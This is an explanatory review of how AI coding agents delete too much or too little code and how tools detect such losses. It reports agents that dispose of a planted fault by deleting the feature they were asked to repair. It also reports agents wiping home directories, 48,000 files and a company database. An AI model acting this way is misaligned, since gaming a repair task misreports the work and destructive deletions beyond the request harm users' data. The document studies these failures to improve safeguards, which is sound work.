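A model can also satisfy a request by deleting the code it was supposed to repair. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted faults in 25 pull requests, each of which added a small feature to an open-source project. Most of the faults broke a project rule, such as a ban on one part of the program importing another. Claude Code had to review each pull request, fix any problems and keep its changes minimal. Each of three models attempted every pull request five times, making 125 attempts per model.

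Claude Fable 5.1, the largest of the three, got rid of the fault by removing the new feature in 44 of its 125 runs, usually by deleting a file. Sonnet 5.5 did so in 31 and Haiku 4.5 in 13. The instruction to keep changes minimal did not prevent this, perhaps because deleting one new file can be the shortest way to remove a fault. Fable 5.1 also removed the feature in 5 of 25 runs on pull requests that had no fault, and made unnecessary code edits in the other 20.

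Wynter then gave the agents reports from an automatic checker that located each fault and also objected when a newly added file disappeared.

| Runs that removed the feature (of 125) | No checker | Checker without the deletion warning | Checker with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

For Haiku and Sonnet, the reduction came from the deletion warning, since locating the faults without it made little or no difference. Wynter's company sells the checker. The agents had no compiler and could not run tests, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

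The warning covers only missing or emptied files, so it does not catch smaller deletions inside a file. Across the whole study, 21 apparent repairs in Python kept the file but deleted the behaviour that the pull request had added. In these cases, the forbidden import was used for a data check, and the agent removed the check instead of moving it.

### When models delete too little

Other evidence points the other way. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, found that models often keep code that they should remove. They examined patches by five models for SWE-bench Verified and compared the lines each model deleted with the lines the project's developer had deleted. Their main measure is deletion recall:

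R = |G ∩ M| / |G|

where G is the set of lines the developer deleted and M the set the model deleted. If the developer deleted ten lines and the model deleted seven of the same ones, R is 0.7. On 197 tasks that all five models solved, average recall ranged from 65% for Kimi K2 to 72% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Low recall doesn't prove that a patch is wrong. A line that the developer rewrote also counts as deleted, and there may be another good way to fix the bug. The researchers therefore looked at what the models had done instead. In 29% of the patches that passed the tests, the model had kept the old logic and added a condition or a bypass around it, a pattern they call Guard-and-Go. If a user asked an agent to stop logging refunds, for example, it might write this:

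```
    if LOG_REFUNDS:
        audit.log(request, result)
```

When `LOG_REFUNDS` is false, the program behaves as requested, but the line that should have been deleted is still there, along with a new setting to maintain.

Tests rarely detect when a model leaves in code it should have deleted. For 34 tasks that involved a lot of deletion, researchers added a check for whether the model had removed the same code as the developer. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, passed the original tests in 63.2% of attempts, but passed both the tests and the new check in only 41.9%.

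Accepted pull requests show a similar difference. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, found that people's pull requests tended to delete more lines than agents' did, and that the gap was larger for deletions than for additions. People's pull requests also touched more files, so they may have been for bigger jobs.

### Deletion as the whole task

In a bug-fixing task, the model has to work out for itself that some code should be deleted. To test deletion by itself, Ebrahimi and colleagues built CanItDelete, a set of 200 tasks based on real edits in which a developer only deleted lines from a file. They chose the hardest from about 79,000 such edits in popular Python and JavaScript projects, favouring long files and deletions in several places. The model received the whole file and a short request, and it succeeded if it removed all of the target code and made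 no other change that mattered.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest of the 12 models, at 79%, and Qwen3-30B scored lowest, at 18%. For ten of the models, most failures left some of the target code in place.

The researchers then gave five of the models more and more help. Telling them to delete the code completely, without guards or other workarounds, changed the success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Naming the functions or regions raised it by 0 to 7 points over the original request. Giving the exact lines raised it by 6.5 to 31.5 points. The table shows the results in percent, before and after the models received the exact lines.

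| Model | Success | Target code left behind | Target removed, other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6 → 97.7 | 14.5 → 0.6 | 6.9 → 1.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5 → 87.5 | 15.0 → 3.0 | 18.5 → 9.5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0 → 85.0 | 18.0 → 3.0 | 15.0 → 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0 → 80.5 | 10.0 → 3.0 | 16.0 → 16.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0 → 56.5 | 54.5 → 17.5 | 20.5 → 26.0 |

When given the exact lines to delete, four of the five models almost always removed everything they were supposed to. But GPT-5.6 Sol still failed about one task in five, mostly because it deleted more than the marked lines or made other changes. The files were long, with a median of 1,551 lines, so some of the extra deletions may have been accidental.

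### Why both findings can hold

The errors in both directions make more sense as poor choices about what to remove than as a general tendency to delete too much or too little. A model that tended to delete too much would do well on CanItDelete, and one that tended to delete too little would not remove whole features from pull requests.

A patch can both miss deletions that the developer made and delete lines that the developer kept. On the 197 solved tasks, Opus 4.5 missed 28% of the developer's deletions on average, and 26% of the lines it deleted were ones the developer had kept or only moved. In both over-editing and Guard-and-Go, the model often adds checks and fallbacks when a smaller change would do.

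A training experiment by Ebrahimi and colleagues supports this explanation. They added 12,821 deletion examples to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model then left target code behind in 66.5% of CanItDelete tasks, down from 80.4%, but deleted too much in 16.8%, up from 10.6%. The training made the model delete more without teaching it equally well where to stop.

The instruction "Keep as much of the original code as possible" worked well when almost nothing needed to be deleted, but it could also encourage a model to put a guard around obsolete code that the user wants removed. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Ebrahimi and colleagues tested whether it does. Exact line numbers help most in a deletion task, but a user who knows them can often delete the lines without an agent.

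### How a command bypasses the edit format

A harness can check an edit before applying it, but a shell command starts a separate program that changes the disk directly. The command `rm payments.py` deletes all 23 lines of the file without quoting any of them. Many harnesses screen commands before running them, but a filter that reads only a command's text can't reliably predict what the command will do to the disk.

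Commands also need something like an anchor, usually a path or a variable that holds one, but the shell doesn't check that it points to the intended location. In a July 2026 statement quoted by Willison, Sottiaux described deletions by Codex that happened this way. The model's commands pointed to the user's real HOME folder instead of a temporary one.

Many programs look for their settings in the folder that `HOME` points to. Developers commonly set it to a temporary folder so that a test doesn't touch the user's real settings, and the natural clean-up is to delete that folder afterwards. Sottiaux's statement doesn't give the commands involved, but one way to make this mistake is to set the variable in one shell and run the clean-up in another, where `$HOME` still means the real home directory. Most of the affected users were running Codex without a sandbox and had not switched on its automatic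 review.

Claude models have caused similar accidents. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a "variable collision", in which one name stands for two different things. In September 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes that loss to junctions, which are links that make one folder appear inside another. A program that follows such a link while deleting a folder also deletes files stored elsewhere on the disk.

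*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files, through edits as well as commands, between February 2024 and March 2026. Of the 207 that described actual harm or a working attack, 39% involved deletion and 44% involved overwriting or other writes. In 42%, the harm extended outside the project's folder. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, which the shell reads as the home directory. Others misunderstood the job. One deleted files it should have archived, and another deleted all of a project's code when asked to remove only the files it had created. People mostly report accidents, so these figures don't show how often agents cause them.

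### What the usual protections can restore

Some protections stop a deletion from happening, while others only help afterwards.

| Protection | What it can stop | What it can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Changes outside the folders it opens to the agent | Nothing |
| Confirmation | A command that the user recognises as dangerous | Nothing |
| Version control | Nothing | Saved versions of the files it tracks |
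| Backup | Nothing | Files as they were at the last backup |

A sandbox that keeps the agent out of the home directory would have prevented the Codex losses. It can't protect the project, because the agent needs to change files there. Sandboxes also block some legitimate work, such as builds and tests. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers to rerun blocked commands without the sandbox led users to turn it off.

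Asking for confirmation works only if the user understands the command. A prompt that shows `$HOME` doesn't show which folder the variable currently refers to. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 of the 290 reports, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for them to judge the action.

Version control, usually Git, can restore files as they were at the last commit. If a user adds a timeout to payments.py and an agent deletes the file before the user commits the change, Git can restore the old 23 lines but not the timeout. Git also doesn't track files outside the project or any that the user has told it to ignore. It normally stores its history in a folder inside the project, which an agent can also delete, so a copy on another machine is safer. Git can also recover lines that a model removed in an ordinary edit if an earlier commit contains them, but someone has to notice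 that they are missing first.

Backups can cover data that Git doesn't, including data that isn't in ordinary files. Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Cursor's agent had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Git can help recover from that only if the data is also in the repository. A backup can restore the database to its state when the backup was made, provided the agent can't delete the backup too.

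Of the users in Zhong and colleagues' reports whose outcome was known, 31% could recover easily, for example with Git, and 29% could recover with considerable effort, for example from backups. The other 40% suffered permanent harm, though this group includes leaked passwords and keys as well as lost files.

YoloFS, a proposed system, holds every change in a temporary area until the user accepts it. It also shows the agent which files each command changed and lets the agent undo those changes. The tests used 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as a build or a code formatter, silently deleted or overwrote files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and the changes in the other three were still waiting for the user's decision. In one of those three,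 a deployment script had copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The agent saw the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment.

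## Whether a model can spot what was removed

An agent could reread a file after editing it, or a second model could review the result. Rereading only the new file is a weak check because payments.py is still valid code without the audit line in `refund`, and nothing in it shows that a line is missing. The reviewer also needs the old version, and then has to notice that one of its lines is missing from the new one.

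*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 models could identify lines removed from a document. Each model received the original and a copy from which a program had removed about 10% of the lines, and had to list the missing ones. The 4,302 documents were poems, number sequences and GitHub pull requests, and the prompts averaged about 5,000 tokens. The pull requests were diffs with 10 to 200 changed lines, so the models were looking for lines missing from a diff rather than from a source file.

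### How many missing lines the models found

The benchmark's F1 score combines precision and recall. Precision, P, is the share of the lines the model listed that had been removed. Recall, R, is the share of the removed lines that the model listed.

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose ten lines are missing from a 100-line document and the model lists 12, of which eight are right. Precision is 67%, recall is 80% and F1 is 73%. A model that listed all 100 original lines would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, for an F1 of 18%.

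| F1 score (%) | GitHub diffs | Poems | Numbers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 30.9 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 40.0 | 72.7 | 96.0 | 69.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.7 | 73.5 | 91.4 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4 | 38.4 | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 17.3 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 14.7 |

No model scored above 40.0 on the diffs. Having models write out their reasoning before answering raised Claude's average score by only 2.7 points and Gemini's by 7.6. Gemini's reasoning was on average 5.7 times as long as the original document, and Fu and colleagues suspect that models were rebuilding the text to find the gaps.

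Three of the models were also tested on finding added lines instead of removed ones. They scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on diffs. The gap between finding additions and finding deletions is probably exaggerated, because the added lines came from a Harry Potter dataset. Such a line stands out in a code diff even without the original for comparison. Adding ordinary lines of code would have made a fairer comparison.

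The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single lost audit line may be especially hard to catch. Fu and colleagues suggest that a higher omission rate produces more runs of consecutive missing lines, which a model can list together. *No More Free Lunch* (Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes scattered single deletions as hard and large gaps as easy. However, part of the effect may come from how F1 is calculated. If a model always finds 80% of the missing lines and wrongly lists five others, its F1 is 84% with 50 lines missing but 57% with five.

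### Does attention explain the failures?

Fu and colleagues think the cause lies in how attention works. A deleted line leaves no token in the copy for the model to attend to. The line is still in the original, but to notice the deletion, the model has to work out that nothing in the copy matches it.

To test this, the researchers put a marker, either `<missing line>` or ten underscores, wherever they had removed a line. Scores rose by about 16 points on average across three models and both markers, a relative gain of 35.7%. With the `<missing line>` marker and thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on diffs rose from 35.7 to 64.9.

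The result fits the explanation but doesn't rule out others. A marker also shows the position and number of the missing lines, which would help any reader. Empty gaps alone don't easily explain why the same model scored 96 on numbers and 40 on diffs, although regular steps between numbers can make a gap easier to see.

A later experiment casts more doubt on the low scores for diffs. *Croissant Tasks* (2026), a paper on making benchmarks easier to reproduce, includes a rerun of AbsenceBench with Claude 4 Sonnet, a newer model from 2025. The model scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers but only 44.7 on diffs. Its recall on diffs was 99.9%, so the low score came from its precision of 28.8%. The model listed about 13 lines per diff when fewer than four were missing.

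Picking lines at random can't account for that recall. With about 10% of the eligible lines removed, an average diff must have had around 38 eligible lines, and a random 13 would include only about a third of those removed. Claude 4 Sonnet could evidently find the gaps, but it also reported many that weren't there. A more generic prompt made this worse, as the model listed twice as many lines and its score fell to 23.4.

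In the first full run, the model often failed to follow its instructions on long prompts, and the pooled score over all documents was 71.3. The score rose to 96.1 after the researchers divided the work into chunks, added checks on the output and reran the chunks that failed. An agent that rereads its own file once does so without these safeguards.

### When there is no copy to compare

AbsenceBench is an easy version of the problem, because every remaining line is identical in both texts. An agent that restructures code or rewrites a report may change nearly every line and still be expected to keep the content. Doctors face the same problem with AI systems that listen to a consultation and write the clinical note.

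Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether a second model, acting as judge, could find errors in such notes by reading them alongside the transcript. They made 293 notes that each lacked one fact from the consultation and 202 that each had one added or altered statement. Every flawed note had a clean twin, and the main measure was

D = P(flawed note scores lower) + ½ P(tie)

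where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Two of these versions, rerun with a Gemini model, showed the same gap.

Asking the judge to check for completeness mostly made it more likely to fault any note, whether or not something was missing. Voting and automatic rewriting of the prompt didn't produce a usable check either. Replacing the open question "is anything missing?" with many closed questions helped. In the fact-by-fact method, a model first lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note. A second step removes unsupported facts and grades the rest by importance. The judge then decides whether each fact is present in the note, and the system flags the note if a critical fact is absent. A single long prompt with room for reasoning can carry out similar steps.

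| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score, eight votes | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Yes or no, eight votes | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Fact by fact, in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact by fact, in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Even the better method missed almost two thirds of the flawed notes. It did better on critical facts, catching 59% of those omissions.

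The study's results on a smaller test set also bear on the attention explanation. The judge scored 0.57 on omissions by itself, 0.63 when the researchers gave it the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, and 0.79 when they asked for a separate verdict on each fact. The list alone gave the judge something to attend to, but most of the gain came from making it answer about each fact.

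For payments.py, the list could include "`refund` writes each result to the audit log". The item should name `refund`, because a check for `audit.log(request, result)` anywhere in the file would still pass if `refund` lost that line, since `charge` and `void` also contain it. Fox and colleagues' methods had this weakness. When a full restatement of the missing fact survived elsewhere in the note, the stepwise method caught none of the 57 cases and the single prompt caught four. AbsenceBench avoids the problem in its diffs by removing only lines that occur once.

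Models also struggle to notice when an item is missing from a short list. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 reviewed sets of acceptable answers, some with a wrong member and others with a member missing. It reliably noticed wrong members, but it reported a missing member no more often when a set was incomplete than when it was complete. This held even when the prompt listed all 15 candidate words and gave an exact rule for which ones belonged.

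### What a text comparison finds

When the old file still exists, a program can do the comparison. Tools such as `diff` look for a long sequence of lines that appears in the same order in both versions. They report every other line of the old file as removed and every other line of the new file as added. Suppose the agent adds the timeout to `refund` but drops the audit line. The comparison prints this:

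```
@@ -9,10 +9,9 @@
     return result
 
 
-def refund(payment_id, amount):
+def refund(payment_id, amount, timeout=30):
     request = {"type": "refund", "id": payment_id, "amount": amount}
-    result = gateway.send(request)
-    audit.log(request, result)
+    result = gateway.send(request, timeout=timeout)
     return result
 
 
```

A diff marks the lost line with a minus sign. On a file of this size, the comparison takes a few milliseconds and uses no tokens. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve their tasks in time proportional to the length of the text.

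The output still needs some interpretation. A function that moves to another part of the file shows up as removed in one place and added in another. Where lines repeat, the program may also mark a different copy from the one the model dropped. If `void` disappears, for example, the program could mark the end of `refund` as removed and the identical end of `void` as kept, though the count of removed lines would still be correct.

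Its real limitation is that it knows nothing about the request. The table shows four possible edits.

| Edit to payments.py | Lines removed | Lines added | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the timeout correctly | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Add the timeout, lose the audit line in `refund` | 3 | 2 | No |
| Add the timeout, lose `void` | 9 | 2 | No |
| Stop logging refunds, as requested | 1 | 0 | Yes |

### Limits on removed lines

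The simplest rule is to stop an edit for review if it shortens the file by more than a set number or percentage of lines. A 20% limit would have stopped the Cursor edit that shortened a Makefile by 72% and the OpenCode edit that shortened a LaTeX document by 41%. It would also stop the edit that removes `void`.

No such limit can distinguish the lost audit line from the requested deletion in the last row of the table, because both shorten the file by one line. A limit on the total can also miss a loss when the agent adds new code. If an agent drops `void` and adds a seven-line function, the length of the file doesn't change.

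A more precise rule counts the copies of each line x before and after the edit:

lost(x) = max(n_old(x) − n_new(x), 0)

The audit line appears three times in the old file and twice in the new one, so one copy is lost. A line that only moves has a loss of zero, so moved functions don't cause false alarms as long as the program ignores changes in indentation.

The rule still reports the two lines that had to change for the timeout request. The program can filter these out by checking whether each removed line is similar to an added one, using the same character-based similarity that OpenCode uses for near matches. The old and new `def refund` lines are 72% similar and the two `gateway.send` lines 67%, but the audit line is only about 40% similar to anything the agent added. With a threshold of 50%, the program would report only the audit line.

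That threshold works for this example but could fail on others. A long line that loses one condition still closely resembles its old version, so the filter would hide the loss. For broad rewrites, the list could contain hundreds of unmatched lines. Comparing only the public interface would give a shorter list and report the loss of `void`, but it would miss the audit line.

### Whether seeing the diff helps

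None of these studies tested reviewers on the same edit with and without a diff. The closest evidence in AbsenceBench is the marker experiment, in which models scored higher when shown the position of each gap. A diff also shows the missing text, so the reviewer doesn't have to find it.

Agents can act on deletion warnings, as they did in Wynter's experiment, and on lists of changed files, as they did in YoloFS. But they can also misjudge a deletion they have seen.

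People can also overlook a visible deletion. Any ordinary diff of the commit would have shown the Makefile's lost shortcuts as removed lines. But human reviewers may not share the models' particular weakness at spotting omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors. They caught only a quarter to a third of each.

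Fox and colleagues' results suggest a way to combine the two methods for code. A program would list the unmatched lines, and a model would answer a yes-or-no question about each, such as "Does adding a timeout to `refund` require removing its audit line?" The model would then judge deletions without having to find them. The reviewing model should probably not be the agent that made the edit, because that agent may already have a reason for the deletion, as Cursor's agent did with the Makefile.

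## How breaking-change detectors work and what they find in agents' code

A breaking-change detector compares only the public interfaces of two versions of a program, meaning the functions, classes and parameters that other code can use. Library developers run these tools before a release to find changes that could make their users' programs fail. *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 97 studies of such changes and counts 43 ways of detecting them.

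### From two versions to a list of warnings

The most common kind of detector never runs the code. It works in four steps:

1. Parse the old and the new version.
2. List the public functions, classes and other named items in each, with their parameters and types.
3. Match the items in the two lists by name.
4. Apply a rule to every item that has no match or whose details have changed.

Latappy, Degueule and colleagues (2025), in *Roseau*, define these steps for Java libraries. If S is the set of all named items in a version, its public interface is

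A = {s ∈ S : exported(s)}

where exported(s) is true if code outside the library can use s. Let A′ be the interface of the new version. If an item in A has no match in A′, the new version has removed it, which is always a breaking change. If an item in A′ has no match in A, it is new and usually harmless. If an item is in both, the rules compare its details, such as its return type. A renamed function counts as one removal and one addition, because the detector matches only by name.

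Some additions to a library break its users' code. Suppose a library has an internal class A and a public class B built on it, and a user has written a class C built on B. If the library's developers give A a new abstract method, which every concrete class built on A must implement, C no longer compiles, even though the user's code never mentions A.

Java marks public code with keywords, but Python has only a convention that a name starting with an underscore is private. A detector that follows this convention gives no warning when an agent deletes a helper called `_check_limit`.

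### Running the detector on payments.py

For the old version of payments.py, the second step produces this list:

```
charge(payment_id, amount)
refund(payment_id, amount)
void(payment_id)
```

It does not include the functions' bodies. The table shows what happens after four possible edits. It uses the wording of the rules in *Checking APIs*, the documentation of Griffe, a detector for Python.

| Edit to payments.py | Change to the list | Warning |
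|---|---|---|
| Add `timeout=30` to `refund` | One optional parameter more | None |
| The same, but lose the audit line in `refund` | One optional parameter more | None |
| The same, but lose `void` | `void` is missing | "Public object was removed" |
| Add `timeout` to `refund` without a default value | One required parameter more | "Parameter was added as required" |

The detector reports the loss of `void` whether the model stopped writing too early or deleted the function on purpose, but it misses the loss of the audit line because the first two edits leave the same list.

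The user may have asked for the required timeout in the last row so that every caller has to choose one. The warning would still be correct, because an existing call such as `refund("p1", 20)` now fails, but the agent would have done what the user wanted. The detector would also warn about `void` if the user had asked the agent to delete it.

Some of the rules catch errors other than deletions. If the agent swapped `payment_id` and `amount` in the definition of `refund`, old calls would still run but with the two values reversed. Griffe warns when a parameter moves or its default value changes, but it does not yet compare return types.

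### Detectors for Python

By default, Griffe compares the current code with the latest tagged version in Git, but developers can choose any earlier commit. They can also run it automatically on every pull request, with the check failing if Griffe finds any breaking change. The required timeout would fail this check even though the user asked for it.

AexPy, a research prototype from 2022, builds both versions of a package, extracts their modules, classes, functions and attributes, and adds type information. It then pairs the items across the two versions and grades each change by severity. *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (2024) gives removed modules and new required parameters as examples of what AexPy detects.

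Python programs can create functions or give them second names while running, so static analysis, which reads the source code without running it, can miss some of them. AexPy therefore combines static analysis with reflection, which involves loading the package and inspecting its contents. Chen and colleagues report that AexPy found 86.9% of known breaking changes and that 93.5% of its warnings were correct.

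Detection is harder in JavaScript, which also doesn't require code to declare types. In the review, one tool that infers types from running programs found only 14 of 176 breaking changes, and another found about 60%.

### A detector for a compiled language

Java programs declare their types, which makes the comparison more reliable. Latappy and colleagues tested their detector Roseau and two established ones on 267 small artificial changes, 86 of which were harmless. To determine whether each change was breaking, they wrote a short program that used the affected item, then tried to compile it against the new version and to run the already compiled program with that version.

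| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| japicmp | 90% | 82% |
| Revapi | 85% | 97% |
| Roseau | 98% | 99% |

These scores measure how well the rules cover the ways a Java interface can change, but not how often a warning matters. Removing a function does no harm if nobody calls it. Chen and colleagues report that japicmp lists far more breaking changes than ever cause trouble, and that only about 12% of library updates stop a user's program from building.

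Roseau is also fast. It checked each of 60 popular libraries in under two seconds, and Java's standard library, with 4 million lines, in 19 seconds. It went through 6,839 commits of Google's Guava library in 13 minutes. The older detectors need compiled code, and compiling and packaging a single Guava commit took 69 seconds on average.

Much of this speed comes from skipping the bodies of functions, which the researchers call "diet" parsing.

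In February 2016, a single Guava commit caused 270 warnings because the developers deliberately removed 270 methods that they had added earlier. No rule about interfaces could have distinguished this deletion from an accidental one.

Adding a timeout parameter has a different effect in Java than in Python, because a Java method's identity includes its parameter types and Java has no default values for parameters. If an agent added a timeout to a Java version of `refund`, Roseau would find no match for the old method and report it as removed. To avoid the warning, the agent would have to keep the old two-parameter method beside the new one.

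### Detectors for web interfaces

Developers often describe a web service's interface in a file that follows the OpenAPI standard. The file lists the addresses the service answers, the parameters each one takes and the responses it returns. A detector can compare two versions of this file the same way it compares two lists of functions.

The tool oasdiff detects breaking changes in web interfaces. Its listing on pkg.go.dev, a site for Go packages, has separate rules for new required parameters and new optional ones, as in the Python example. Chen and colleagues report that researchers have used oasdiff on the histories of 3,271 web interfaces.

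If a project has no such file, AutoGuard can generate one from the source code of services written with Spring Boot, a Java framework. According to the review, it is 100% accurate for the methods of a web interface and runs in 11 seconds. But AutoGuard doesn't detect when a service returns differently structured data under the same status code. A program that reads the refund's number from a certain field would then fail without warning from the detector.

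### Detectors that run the code

Some detectors find changes in behaviour by running the old and new versions of the code and comparing the results. GILESI, a detector for Java, records the inputs, outputs and exceptions of every call to a library during its users' tests, then looks for differences between versions. In an evaluation, it found 96% of the planted behaviour changes, while the tests alone found 89%.

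Even this method would probably miss the lost audit line, because removing it changes only what is logged, not what `refund` returns. Chen and colleagues say GILESI can't observe such side effects, including writes to files. They conclude that no approach they reviewed reliably detects behaviour changes that leave the interface unchanged.

### Breaking changes in agents' pull requests

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of detection to compare agents with people. Its data came from a collection of pull requests described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). The collection covers five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) up to 1 August 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

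The researchers kept five kinds of pull requests for Python projects: new features, bug fixes, performance improvements, refactoring and chores (routine upkeep). They then split each pull request into patches, where a patch is the change to one file in one commit, so a file that changes in three commits counts as three patches. They dropped tests, examples and anything else outside the core Python code.

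| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests in Python projects | 7,191 | 1,402 |
| Pull requests of the five kinds | 4,798 | 1,026 |
| Patches in them | 75,467 | 93,044 |
| Patches to core Python code | 23,333 | 36,991 |
| Patches with a potential breaking change | 805 (3.45%) | 2,733 (7.40%) |
| Pull requests with at least one | 11.3% | 21.18% |

AexPy and similar tools compare complete versions of a package, but the researchers had only diffs, so they wrote their own detector. For each hunk of a diff, it rebuilds the code before and after the change, parses both pieces and applies 17 patterns for removals, modifications and additions, drawn from AexPy's research paper.

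By this measure, agents broke interfaces about half as often as people did. Claude Code had the highest rate of the five agents, at 5.10%, and Codex the lowest, at 2.62%. The rates also varied with the kind of work.

| Patches with a potential breaking change | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
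| Chores | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are more reliable than people when writing new code but riskier when maintaining old code. They recommend stricter review of agents' refactorings and chores.

### A few large pull requests may explain the gap

The human rate of 7.40% depends heavily on new-feature work. Every other kind of human work had a rate of 5.32% or lower, so at least 85% of the human patches must have come from feature pull requests for the overall rate to reach 7.40%.

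Features are much less common among people's pull requests. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that they made up 28% of people's pull requests in the same collection, across all programming languages. Some of the feature pull requests in the Python study must have been very large.

Human pull requests contained about 36 core patches on average, and agents' contained about five. Yet Pham and Ghaleb found that typical pull requests were similar in size, with a median of four changed files for people and three for agents, and about 90 changed lines for both. Breaking changes were also concentrated. Among pull requests with at least one breaking change, those by people had an average of about 13 patches containing breaking changes, compared with 1.5 for agents.

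Merge commits could have produced some of these patches. Developers who work on a feature for weeks regularly merge the project's latest code into their own copy, and the resulting commit can contain everything that other people changed in the meantime. Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) removed changes from merge commits in an earlier study of performance work from the same collection, *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* These made up 10,166 of the 15,284 records of changed files. Ferdous and colleagues describe no such step. If they kept the merge commits, their human rate includes changes that the pull requests' authors didn't make.

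The share of pull requests with a breaking change (11.3% against 21.18%) is less sensitive to a few huge cases, because each pull request counts only once. But a pull request with more patches has more chances to include a breaking change, so size could also explain part of that difference.

### Agents and people did different work

The two groups of pull requests also came from different projects. According to Peng and colleagues, the agents' pull requests came from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, and the human ones from projects with at least 500. For their own later study, they rebuilt the collection with the same threshold for both groups and matched the pull requests by week.

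Agents and people also did different kinds of work. In Pham and Ghaleb's analysis, the third and fourth most common tasks were documentation and tests for agents, and chores and build system changes for people. Ferdous and colleagues compared rates within one kind of work, which removes some of this difference. It can't remove all of it, because a "chore" can mean updating a version number or deleting an outdated module.

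The finding about maintenance is more plausible than the overall comparison. Refactoring often renames and moves functions, so it should change interfaces more often than fixing a bug does. Chen and colleagues also found that maintenance and design improvements account for more breaking changes than new features do. The agents' figures fit this pattern, while the human figures look unusual because features rank highest.

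The comparison doesn't establish that agents are worse at maintenance than people, because the human rates for refactoring and chores may be based on few pull requests. At most about 15% of the human patches came from the four other kinds of work combined.

Some of the functions that agents remove may also be very new. Pham and Ghaleb tracked functions and classes that pull requests had added. Developers or agents later removed 7.3% of those added by agents, typically within three days, and 4.1% of those added by people, typically after 34 days. Removing a three-day-old function is a breaking change under the detectors' rules, but anyone's code is less likely to depend on a function that new.

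### What the confidence scores measure

Ferdous and colleagues also tested whether a confidence score in the data could predict breaking changes. Nearly all the agents' pull requests scored 8, 9 or 10 out of 10. The share of patches with a breaking change was 3.94% at a score of 8, 3.96% at 9 and 3.16% at 10. Because even patches with the highest score sometimes had breaking changes, the score is of little use for deciding what to review.

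The researchers treat the score as the agent's confidence in its own code and call the result a "Confidence Trap". However, the score could instead be a GPT model's confidence in its label for the pull request. In describing the data, Li and colleagues say that a GPT model labelled each pull request by its purpose, and they mention no confidence reported by agents.

Models that label text tend to give high confidence scores like these. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini sorted 278,790 review conversations by type and rated its confidence at 8 or more in 96.4% of cases. If the scores in Ferdous and colleagues' data have the same origin, they measure a model's confidence that a pull request was, for example, a bug fix, and there would be no reason to expect them to predict breaking changes.

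### What the warnings count

To check their detector, Ferdous and colleagues randomly sampled 94 of the 3,538 patches it had flagged, and two of them reviewed the sample separately. One confirmed 90 of the warnings (95.7%) and the other 88 (93.6%), so most of the warnings describe a change that matches one of the patterns.

The sample included patches by both agents and people, and people had written 77% of the flagged patches. A random sample of 94 would contain only about 21 from agents, too few to show whether the detector was equally precise for both groups.

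Nobody checked a sample of the patches that the detector didn't flag, so its recall is unknown. The 86.9% for AexPy doesn't apply here, because AexPy examines whole packages and this detector examines fragments. If the detector misses a larger share of breaking changes in one group's patches than in the other's, the comparison between the groups is off by an unknown amount.

Fragments can also cause false alarms. Suppose an agent moves `void` from payments.py to a new file called voids.py and adds this line to payments.py:

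```
from voids import void
```

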